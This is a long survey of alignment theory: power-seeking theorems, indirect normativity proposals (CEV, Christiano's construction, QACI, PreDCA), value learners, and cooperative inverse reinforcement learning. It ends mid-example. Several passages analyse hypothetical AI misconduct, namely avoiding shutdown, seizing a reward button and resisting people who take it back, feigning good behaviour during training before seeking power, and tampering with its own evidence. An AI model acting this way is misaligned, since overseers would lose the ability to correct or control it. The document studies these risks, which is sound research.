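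Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful machine could take the Earth's resources as well as those elsewhere, unless stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yielded. They are replying to writers who had suggested that such a machine would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant elsewhere.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the first two results unsurprising, since an agent that cares nothing for people will treat them much as he treats coffee beans. He also objects that designers choose the weights, and could give the people's region a large weight so that resources flow into it. The example with double weight shows that this is not enough, because the agent also has to value the states of the region that people value. But Thorstad is right that the theorems do not show how likely designers are to get this wrong. They apply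 to an agent with a certain kind of utility function, and do not establish that most utility functions are of that kind.

### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They work with Markov decision processes that have finitely many states, and they attach a reward to each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward *t* steps away counts for γᵗ of its value. Let V(s) be the highest total reward the agent can expect from state *s* under a reward function R. Then

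POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where the average is over some distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state then has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent receives one random reward forever. A state where the agent can either stay or move to a neighbouring state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

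These figures depend on the distribution. If it puts all the reward on the shutdown state, shutdown has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore use a comparison that does not require choosing a distribution. They take a reward function and consider every way of permuting its rewards among the states. By their definition, "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, for every starting reward function, at least as many permutations favour the first action as the second.

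For example, a robot in a corridor can switch itself off or go through a door into a hall. From the hall it can go to the library or the workshop, and it stays wherever it ends up. It maximises its long-run average reward, so rewards in the corridor and the hall do not matter. The three end states (switched off, in the library and in the workshop) have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, in some order.

| Off | Library | Workshop | Best action |
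|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Switch off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Switch off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Door |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Door |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Door |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Door |

Four of the six orders favour the door. If all six are equally likely and γ is close to 1, the robot's POWER is 5 when it is off and about 8.3 in the hall, where it can choose the larger of two rewards.

The proof works by swapping rewards:

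1. Take any assignment of rewards under which switching off is best.
2. Swap the rewards of the off state and the library. The library now has the highest reward, so the door is best.
3. Two different assignments are still different after the swap.
4. So at least as many assignments favour the door as favour switching off.

The general theorem compares two actions and requires a symmetry in the environment. Swapping states in pairs must turn every pattern of visits available after the first action into one available after the second. The two actions must also lead to states that the agent cannot reach in any other way. If both conditions hold, the second action offers at least as many possibilities and is optimal for most reward functions, whatever the discount rate.

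The robot in the corridor fails this test if it discounts future rewards, because the library is one step further away than the off state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry is hard to satisfy. They prove a second theorem for agents that maximise long-run average reward. This theorem compares only the states or cycles of states where an agent can end up. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so these agents tend to avoid it if they could settle elsewhere. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it better not to walk straight into a ghost, even though few resemble the game's score.

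The action that leads to more POWER is not always the best one. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second move is optimal with probability 2/3, because going to the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. POWER also counts anything the best policy could achieve, whether or not the agent could find that policy. By this measure, a person has the power to win the lottery, because one possible policy is to pick the winning ticket.

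Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent machines will seek power. Their theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

### Agents that are not optimal

Trained systems rarely find optimal policies. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli show that the argument still holds as long as people can *retarget* the system's decision procedure by rearranging its inputs, such as the rewards it receives. Suppose that whenever the procedure chooses from a set of outcomes A, there are *n* rearrangements that would make it choose from a set B instead, and these never produce the same input twice. Then at least *n* times as many inputs lead to B as to A. In the corridor, *n* is 2, because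 the robot's designers could swap the off state's reward with the library's or the workshop's. If the robot switches itself off regardless of its rewards, nobody can retarget it, so the theorem does not apply.

Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the first room contains a key and a later room contains a sword. If an agent knows how to reach both but stays in the first room, it must get a higher reward for the key, so swapping the two rewards will make it leave. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the first room under any such rewards, so swapping them made no difference. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be easier to retarget, and therefore to produce agents that tend more strongly to keep their options open.

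In the same game, whether most reward functions favour survival depends on what they reward. Suppose the player will die unless its first move is to climb down the ladder. If the rewards are for final outcomes, most reward functions favour climbing down, because a living player can reach many more outcomes. But if the rewards are for the five possible first moves, most favour one of the four that are fatal. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent rewarded for its moves less worrying, but also less useful.

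### Goals that come from training

Engineers do not draw goals at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) accounts for this by defining a *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end.

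Now suppose the agent enters a new situation from which it cannot return to any state it visited in training, and one of its options is to shut down. Permuting the rewards of the new states doesn't change how well a goal fits the training data, so the permuted goals are in the set too. If the agent could keep revisiting *n* new states, and it gives enough weight to future rewards, then at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

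This result depends on how the rewards are modelled. Krakovna and Kramar assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, while it collects other rewards on every visit. If every state had a negative reward, the agent could have a reason to shut down quickly. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem because their agent keeps collecting its reward in the shutdown state, so adding the same amount to every reward does not change which actions are best.

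Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training picks this goal at random from the set. The second assumption is doubtful even in their own example. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level, as it had always done. It had learned the wrong goal, but one closely related to its training, whereas a goal drawn at random could attach any reward to any unfamiliar state.

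### Whether positions can be ranked by power

The argument that machines will take power from people needs more than these theorems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that it relies on:

1. Power would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue it.
3. They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

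Bostrom wrote that the first claim implies the second. Thorstad argues that each claim is much harder to establish than the one before.

The claim that power is useful for most goals is hard to state without making it trivial. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without sacrificing anything, then power is obviously useful, as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow points out in a passage quoted in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025). Tarsney looks for a definition that does not refer to the agent's own ends. He models an agent that maximises expected utility as it moves through a tree of choices and chance events to one of finitely many outcomes. The agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over the outcomes. Its utilities are drawn at random, in a way that treats all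 outcomes alike and excludes no pattern of preferences except indifference between all outcomes.

A "wider" range of options can mean several things. If one position offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, as a large supply of money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival roughly fits the first case, because a living agent can act but can also choose to do nothing, which is a dead agent's only option.

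Most real choices fit neither description, because they close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney therefore also counts one range as wider than another if it contains a copy of the other with the outcomes relabelled. This resembles the symmetry that Turner and colleagues use. The agent is then at least as likely to choose the wider range, and more likely if the copy doesn't touch the wider range's edges.

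But many pairs of positions cannot be compared even in this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and then gets one of the other nine at random. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, which leaves each of the rest at 1/12.

| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for one outcome, 1 for the other nine | 1 | 11/12 |
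| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other nine | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first position because it wants the power to prevent the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers the second because it wants the power to promote the one good outcome. Permuting the utilities among the outcomes changes neither preference. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions can reliably predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. To compare these two, we would need to know something about where the agent's goals came from.

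### Whether an agent would pursue what would help it

Thorstad objects to the second claim because agents care about several things at once. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. This is a good objection to Bostrom's wording, but it does not apply directly to Turner and colleagues' theorems, because the reward function in their model already includes everything the agent cares about, including its scruples.

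His stronger objection is that a count of permuted reward functions is not an estimate of how often training would produce them. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives a reward function that favours robbery, but that does not mean he could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, without making him any more likely to commit one.

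This objection seems right, and Turner and colleagues anticipate part of it. They acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer the objection by considering only goals that fit the training data, but they still treat those goals as equally likely.

A better reply would describe how training could produce such goals, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) proposes one way. A system with a misaligned goal behaves well in training because it expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. This earns it high rewards, which reinforce the goal that led it to behave well. After training, it seeks power more directly. This argument does not depend on counting goals, but it is informal and assumes that the system already has a misaligned goal of broad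 scope and can predict how its supervisors will respond.

Thorstad doubts that capable systems would have goals so far from what people want. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give tumours to everyone alive in order to cure cancer quickly, and it answered that it would not, giving sound moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands the instruction better than the machines in the classic examples do. It is weaker evidence of how a system would act, because, as Yudkowsky stressed, a machine may describe human values correctly but pursue something else.

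Another objection concerns how modellers count states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Suppose the off switch in the corridor example leads to a choice of three dreams, and the robot can stay in any of them. There are now five end states, each equally likely to have the highest reward, so three-fifths of the permutations favour the switch.

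If agents would behave this way, designers have an easy remedy. If they would not, because a sensible agent would see little difference between one dream and another, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown. One could reply that useful goals distinguish between states of the outside world but not between dreams. This is plausible, but it assumes something about which goals machines will have, and counting permutations was meant to avoid such assumptions.

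Gallow has examined how much follows from very weak assumptions about an agent's desires. According to Thorstad's 2024 paper, Gallow finds that agents would tend to preserve their options and present goals, and to leave less of the future to chance. Avoiding shutdown fits the tendency to preserve options, but disempowering humanity may not. Gallow argues that doing so could close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

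Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the claim that agents tend to preserve their goals in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They argue that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to its goals, because it no longer has the abandoned one. An obvious reply is that an agent deciding whether to change its goal will judge the results by its current goal. The theorems on power do not settle this dispute, because they hold the agent's goal fixed. Tarsney, for example, assumes that agents are certain their utilities will not change.

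### When the prize is nearly absolute power

Thorstad's third claim concerns how far an agent would go in seeking power. Most people want some money, but few want to rule the world. POWER measures an agent's ability to achieve its own goals, and an agent might seek it to benefit humanity or save the whales. One agent can also gain power without another losing it. Tarsney gives the example of a group ordering a pizza, where everyone would defer to anyone who asked for a different topping, so each person has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not defer to one another.

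The best reply to Thorstad here uses the extreme case of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every expected-utility maximiser, whether easy or hard to please, likes absolute power at least as much as any other position, so the difficulty of ranking positions disappears. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to better predict the behaviour of machines with a good chance of gaining such power than that of machines in a world of many strong rivals.

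The agent must still weigh an attempt to seize control against what it expects without one. Suppose its best outcome has a utility of 1 and its worst 0, and that an attempt leads to one or the other. An agent that expects a utility of 0.1 without an attempt will try if its chance of success is above 10%, while one that expects 0.95 will try only if its chance is above 95%.

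## Defining the goal as what people would want on reflection

An agent that could bring about any outcome would need a goal whose best outcome people would welcome. The results on imperfect proxies suggest that nobody will write such a goal by listing what people value. A designer could instead describe a process for working out the right goal and tell the machine to pursue whatever goal the process would produce. Bostrom calls this strategy *indirect normativity*. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of specifying a machine's values as those a rational agent would hold under idealised conditions. The designer must still specify the process, and the machine must act sensibly before it knows the result.

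### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces his proposal with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside. In fact it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition* is box B, because that is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. To *extrapolate* a volition is to predict what an improved version of a person would choose. CEV makes four improvements:

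- People know more, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- They think faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a much simpler method.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. If Fred decides to murder Steve out of a hatred that Fred himself disapproves of, killing Steve is not part of his volition.
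- They have "grown up farther together", so the prediction includes how they would influence one another.

Such predictions can be unreliable. A volition has *spread* if the person might end up wanting any of several things. It has *muddle* if the person would contradict himself, for instance by refusing a banana when he has one and demanding it when he doesn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

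*Coherence* is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, without strong opposition. This differs from a majority vote, because a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky gives no formula for weighing these preferences.

The machine needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes now, but a poor reason to fill their lives with cheesecake. If human wishes turn out too chaotic to predict, the machine should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

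Yudkowsky thought a list of moral rules would be a mistake even if someone could make a machine obey it. One reason was that the list would omit some values, a problem Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later formalised. If people had 245 drives, ten commandments would at best give the machine rough copies of ten of them.

A list also preserves its authors' mistakes. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and some present custom may look as bad to later generations. The programmers, whom Yudkowsky calls "ordinary shmucks", deserve no more say in such matters than anyone else. He therefore intended CEV only as an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure for working out what people would want in its place. They might want a better way of extrapolating, a constitution, or no such machine at all, in which case the machine would shut itself down.

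Yudkowsky left most of the method unspecified. The paper describes the step from knowledge of Fred's brain to Fred's volition as "something complicated". He called spread, muddle and distance ad hoc. Within two days of writing the essay, he had decided that the rules about coherence might not belong in the initial dynamic, because a machine that always has to compromise could hardly agree to stop. He had also not resolved a circularity in the definition, since the machine's goal depends on predictions about a future that the machine itself is one of the main forces shaping. Finally, he acknowledged that different satisfactory starting procedures might rewrite themselves into procedures with different results. If so, the programmers' choice of a starting point could matter far more than he wanted.

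His later summary in *What I Think, If Not Why* is no easier to turn into a program. It proposes that the machine "superpose the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species" and replace its own code with whatever code has the most coherent support.

### A utility function defined by an imaginary computation

Paul Christiano, who wrote most of his proposal while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, began with one person instead of all humanity. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* contains his informal definition. The utility of a world *w* is how good he would judge *w* to be "after an idealized process of reflection". To make this mathematical, he had to define the person, the process and the judgment. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, does so in three steps:

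1. Collect detailed data, D, about a particular person's brain. Let H be the mathematical model of that person that a brute-force search through possible models would choose as the best explanation of D.
2. Let T be a hypothetical environment in which H can run any program on a computer with unlimited time and memory.
3. Let H work in T for as long as it likes and finally output a number between 0 and 1. That number is the AI's utility, U.

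U can depend on what the AI does, even though U is the result of a fixed calculation that does not take place anywhere. The person in T has enough computing power to simulate whole universes, so he could find the one that contains the AI and output a high number if the AI acts well and a low one if it acts badly. An AI that expects this has a reason to act well, although it has no physical influence on T.

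No real computer could run this calculation, but the AI does not have to. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but impossible in practice to compute exactly. Mathematicians can still estimate it using the prime number theorem, which implies that roughly one in every 9 × 10²⁹ numbers of that size is prime. Similarly, an AI might conclude that a person who had reflected for centuries would give a low score to a world full of torture, without simulating those centuries. If the AI can reason about people as well as people can, it will avoid whatever we can already tell would score badly. It can refine its estimates as it learns more.

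Christiano claimed that this was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

### The objections of 2012

Some readers thought the proposal evaded the problem. One summarised it as a line of pseudocode with two functions, one that makes a causal model of a researcher and one that asks the model to solve friendly AI. Nobody knows how to write either function, and this reader wanted researchers to study human decision-making directly. Defenders replied that the AI could reason about what the functions would return without running them. That answers the complaint about hardware, but it leaves the hard philosophical work to a hypothetical researcher, who might do it badly.

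Another reader compared the person's situation to being kidnapped and locked in a box until he has solved a moral problem. After ten years he might be mentally ill or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with an unlimited computer would first make himself a pleasant place to live and create a community to work with. But the person might then enjoy the company and never get back to work, and he would have to keep his values steady while organising a society.

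The simulated person would also realise quite early that he was hypothetical. Christiano conceded that this might change a person's view of how much hypothetical people matter. If people's values are partly selfish, the simulated people might instruct the AI to serve themselves instead of the living. The reader who raised this last problem thought it also applied to coherent extrapolated volition.

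Another worry was that the AI could influence its own goal. If the person in T predicts what the AI will do, the AI's strategy becomes part of his reasoning, and the AI might pick a strategy that leads him to define an easy goal. One suggested remedy was that the simulated people should take no input and not simulate the AI until they knew how to do so safely. This would work if they were writing a general rule for scoring worlds. But in Christiano's version they output a single number, and if they never consider the AI, nothing it does can affect that number.

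The AI might also do great harm before it understood its goal. It would see early on that more computing power would help it estimate U, so it might turn the Earth into computers and learn only afterwards that U is low for worlds without people. One reader replied that an AI clever enough to see that it should take over the world could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. The reader worried more that, with a realistic amount of computing power, the AI would achieve nothing. But the need to avoid destruction is harder to discover than the need for resources. Resources help with almost any goal, so the AI can seek them while knowing very little about U, whereas it must know a good deal about U to know what to spare.

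A definition can be exact and still give an AI almost no information it can use. One thought experiment replaces the brain data D with a *cryptographic hash* of D, a short code that is easy to compute from the data and practically impossible to reverse. The definition of H then begins with a search through all possible data for the data that produce this code. If the code is long enough to identify D, the value of U is exactly the same as before. People who know where the code came from can still say that torture would score badly, but an AI that has only the definition can't, unless it can break the hash.

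In reply, Christiano suggested that the AI could notice how well people predict one another and ask them. The critic answered that the AI would not know what to ask, since nobody can formally define "torture". Unhashed brain data are surely more informative than a hash. How much more depends on the AI, and the thought experiment provides no way to estimate it.

Christiano later agreed that another objection was serious. The person who found it did not publish the details, but the discussion turned to blackmail, in which a distant agent gains control of an AI by making credible threats. One reply was that such threats could affect many designs, whether or not they define the AI's goal indirectly.

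### Sending questions to a person through a file

Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal, a European research organisation, to develop goals of this kind. Orthogonal divides its task into writing a formal goal that would lead to good worlds and designing an AI that takes such a goal as input and pursues it. Its main candidate for the goal is *question-answer counterfactual intervals* (QACI), which Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan* connects to CEV. QACI identifies a file on a computer and leaves the person who uses the computer undefined. The full definition, by Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, works roughly like this:

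1. Someone stores a file, *q*, on a computer. The definition considers many possible universes and locates *q* in them. To single out our own, it also looks for two large files of observations, one made before *q* and one after it.
2. It considers what would have happened if the file had contained a different question, *q′*, of the same length. The opening question might be "return a good scoring of actions".
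3. In that imagined future, a person reads *q′*, works on it and saves an answer. The definition locates the answer.
4. It interprets the answer as a piece of mathematics that gives each of the AI's possible actions a score between 0 and 1. The AI tries to choose an action with a high score.

The definition locates a file using pairs of programs. One program splits a state of the universe into the file and everything else, and the other combines everything else with any file of the same length to form a state of the universe. Simpler and faster pairs get more weight. An answer must also include a code that takes a lot of computation to derive from the question and answer together, which is meant to prevent the first program from producing an answer that nobody wrote. The answer can contain further queries, so a person who runs out of time can pass the work on to another imagined interval.

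Orthogonal argues that a file connected to a person is easier to identify than a physical thing such as a diamond, because the definition of a diamond might no longer apply if the AI's understanding of physics changed. The drawback of QACI is that the people who answer the questions get all the power. If they wanted as many diamonds as possible, QACI would produce a machine that maximised diamonds.

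Some of the 2012 problems return in this design. Leake and Persson consider combining the possible scoring rules with a bargaining method that would make threats between rules harder. Leake advises the people in the intervals to avoid large computations, or at least to wait until they have proofs that the computations are safe. Inhabitants of some universes on the list of possible universes might also copy *q* to supply their own answers. The definition is meant to prevent this by preferring the copy closest in time, but Leake still describes "malignancy in the prior" as a crux for goal design.

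The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy proposed a different successor in 2022. In PreDCA, short for *precursor detection, classification and assistance*, the AI works out which programs its universe is running and looks for its precursors, the agents without which it would not exist. It must then separate its human users from other precursors, infer their utility function and maximise it. To decide how well a utility function fits an agent, PreDCA measures how rarely a random policy would do as well by that function. If one policy in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would, the agent scores 10 bits. Simpler utility functions get an advantage, because otherwise one could invent a function that gave any behaviour a high score. PreDCA replaces the long period of reflection with an inference about what its users already want, which brings it close to methods that learn values from behaviour.

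*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* lists QACI and Kosoy's wider research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, among the theoretical work with public results that year. In March 2026, Leake's profile still described Leake as Orthogonal's head of research. Both proposals remain mathematical designs. Nobody can calculate QACI's scores exactly, because they involve sums over infinitely many programs. The other half of Orthogonal's plan, an AI that would pursue such a goal, is a separate research problem.

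### Whether reflection leads to one answer

All these designs except PreDCA assume that an idealised process of reflection is the right authority on values. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the moral questions reappear as technical ones. Under Christiano's proposal, the designer must decide whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. Even whether the model should get hungry is a difficult choice, because a model that never does may think more clearly, but hunger is also part of how people learn to sympathise with those who suffer. If small changes to the model lead to very different utility functions, the designer will have chosen the AI's values without knowing what they are.

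CEV proposes asking people how they would want the extrapolation done. This leaves the problem unsolved, because their answers depend on how much they have already reflected. Suppose procedure A has people meditate alone and procedure B has them argue in groups. People may recommend whichever procedure they have gone through. Both procedures would then be consistent under reflection, so consistency can't be used to choose between them. *Whose expected value?* cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that there is probably no unique privileged reflection process.

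*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting and becoming chief, with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random pattern in Conway's Game of Life would die out. If enough learning would turn the hunter into someone like the scientist, it is unclear why the scientist's wishes should count as the hunter's. Yudkowsky acknowledges this problem with his measure of distance, but he does not say how much distance is too much.

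Leake answers that people's real final values are those they would never want to change, and that apparent changes in values are changes in the means to them. But Leake admits that people "aren't coherent agents enough to have immutable terminal values". If so, the process would partly create the values it was supposed to find.

In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Michael Dale and Bradford Saad say it is far from obvious that AI should be aligned with human preferences at all, and point out that some people are sociopaths or sadists. Extrapolation would remove Fred's wish to kill Steve because Fred disapproves of his own hatred, but it would not remove the cruelty of a sadist who has thought it over and is content with it. CEV would have to rely on other people's opposition to that cruelty.

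A dialogue in Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* defends CEV on different grounds. In it, a programmer must give the machine some goal and does not want to be a "jerk" about it, so the question is which choice would be the least self-serving. Deferring to what everyone would want on reflection is a reasonable answer, even if reflection reveals no moral truth. But if several procedures meet this standard equally well and lead to different futures, the programmer still has to pick one.

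## A machine that must learn the goal of the person it serves

CEV, Christiano's construction and QACI each specify a process of reflection and leave the machine to work out the result. A designer could instead build a machine that treats its goal as unknown and learns about that goal from ordinary evidence, such as what people do while the machine works for them. Two lines of research led to this idea, and only one began with worries about very intelligent machines.

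### Seizing the reward signal

In reinforcement learning, a machine receives rewards and learns to act so as to get more of them. Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that this is a bad way to give goals to a very capable machine:

1. A reinforcement learner's goal is to maximise the reward it expects to receive.
2. Designers reward it for doing what they want, but the reward reaches it through something physical, such as a button or a sensor.
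3. A capable enough machine could take control of the button, which would bring more reward than doing the work.
4. People might try to take the button back, so the machine also has a reason to stop them.

A better schedule of rewards would not help, because the machine would still gain by controlling the button. The first step is the most open to doubt. It is true by definition of an agent that calculates and maximises expected rewards, but an agent trained with rewards may have learned to pursue something else, as the CoinRun agent did.

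Dewey proposed a *value learner* instead. It has many candidate utility functions and a rule for how likely each one is, given everything that has happened to it. Let *h* be a complete history of the agent's observations and actions, from its start to its end. The agent picks the action *a* with the highest value of

Σₕ P(h | past, a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h).

The first sum runs over the possible histories, each weighted by its probability if the agent takes action *a*. The second averages each history's score over the candidate utility functions, weighted by how probable each function is given that history.

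The LessWrong essay *value learners and wireheading* illustrates the formula with a drone that must bring you a sandwich when you are equally likely to be at home or at work. Suppose a sandwich in the right place has utility 10, and checking where you are subtracts 1. Flying straight to either place has an expected utility of 5. Checking first settles which utility function is right before the delivery, so the expected utility is 10 − 1 = 9. This result depends on using P(U | h), the probabilities at the end of the history. If the drone scored its plans by its present fifty-fifty mixture, a sandwich would have utility 5 in either place, and checking would lower the total to 4.

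A value learner is not designed to seek presses of the reward button. Pressing the button changes what the agent observes, but the designer can define P(U | h), the probability of utility function U given the history h, so that the agent's own presses are not evidence of what people want. The difficulty is then defining P(U | h), which Dewey's formula leaves to the designer.

A careless choice brings back a version of the original problem. Suppose the drone believes any text message that gives your location, including one it sent itself. A delivery at home is worth 10, but one at work is worth 6 because the sandwich arrives cold. The drone expects 8 on average if it honestly checks where you are, before any deduction for checking, but 10 if it texts itself "home". *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when agents that learn their values have this kind of incentive, and describes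 an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. The drone would also lose the incentive if it updated by Bayes' rule with a correct model of who sends the messages. Its own message would then be no evidence of where you are, and no action could raise the probability it expects to give to "home".

### Rewards inferred from behaviour

The other line of research supplied methods for finding out what someone wants. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring the reward function behind good behaviour, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the reward function is given and the system has to find good behaviour.

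Ng and Russell wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to build agents that perform well in a particular domain, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. Neither aim had to do with superintelligence. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples of the first aim. For the second, Ng and Russell argued that a reward function often describes behaviour more compactly than a list of what to do in every situation.

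Engineers found many uses for the idea. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a project that inferred an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features of flight and used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. In another project, a robot learned the preferences of guards on patrol so that it could slip past them, which shows that inferring someone's goal is not enough to make a machine serve it.

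An expert's behaviour can also fit many different reward functions. Suppose someone watches an expert send the delivery robot from the depot by the road, and already knows that the customer's door is worth 10 and the depot 0. With one action left, the road is worth 5 and the short cut is worth 8 + 0.2*d*, where *d* is the utility of the ditch. The observer can infer from the expert's choice that *d* is at most −15, but not whether it is −20 or −2,000. Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring a reward function under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This gives a unique answer more often, but the answer may still be wrong.

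### The rules of an assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies these methods to value alignment. It identifies two flaws in the plan of watching people, inferring their reward function and giving it to a robot. The first is that a robot that sees someone wants coffee in the morning would start wanting coffee itself. The second is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as well as possible for her own purposes, as though nobody were watching. But a person who wants a robot to learn to make coffee might explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is and let it try, even if the first cup is undrinkable, instead of just making a cup quickly herself.

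They therefore defined a game between a person and a robot, which later writers call an *assistance game*. It has these parts:

- **States.** Both players see the state of the world, *s*.
- **Actions.** The person has a set of actions and the robot has its own, which may be quite different.
- **Transitions.** A rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions.
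- **Reward parameters.** A set Θ contains the possible descriptions of what the person wants. One of them, θ, is true and never changes. The person knows it and the robot does not.
- **A shared reward function.** For each θ, it gives a number to every combination of a state and two actions. Both players are scored by this number.
- **A starting distribution.** It gives the probability of each initial state and each θ, and both players know it.
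- **A discount rate,** γ, as in the theorems on power.

At each step, both players act, see each other's action and move to the next state. The robot's policy may depend on the states and actions so far, but not on the rewards, which the robot never observes. The robot therefore has no reward signal to take control of, and pressing a button marked "reward" would raise its score only if the person wanted the button pressed.

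The rules don't require the person to teach or the robot to learn, but they do so when it raises their shared score. Alan Fern and colleagues had studied a similar model, the hidden-goal MDP, in 2014, but treated the person as part of the robot's environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made her a player so that the model would include her reasons to teach.

Games in which each player has private information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player must reason about everything the other might have seen. This game is easier because the only private information is θ. It can be restated as a problem for a single coordinator who sees the states and actions but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "if you prefer clips, make clips; otherwise make staples". A single-agent problem like this, in which part of the state is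 hidden, is called a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). If the original game has 100 states and 10 possible values of θ, the POMDP has 100 × 10 = 1,000 states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the coordinator can match any pair of policies in the original game. They also prove that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the players don't need to remember how the robot reached that belief.

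The reduced problem can still be large. With three actions for the person and 10 values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible rules to consider at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential growth. Because the person knows θ, an algorithm can find her best action for each θ separately, given how the robot would respond, instead of searching through every rule. The method also works when the person is not perfectly rational.

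The solution assumes that both players agree on a plan before the person learns θ. Engineers can program a robot to follow such a plan, but they can't program a person to do so. If several plans are equally good, the person and the robot may also choose different ones.

### Paperclips and staples

A small game from the 2016 paper shows why doing what would be best if one were acting alone can be a poor way to teach. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She moves first, making two clips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees what she made, then makes 90 clips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

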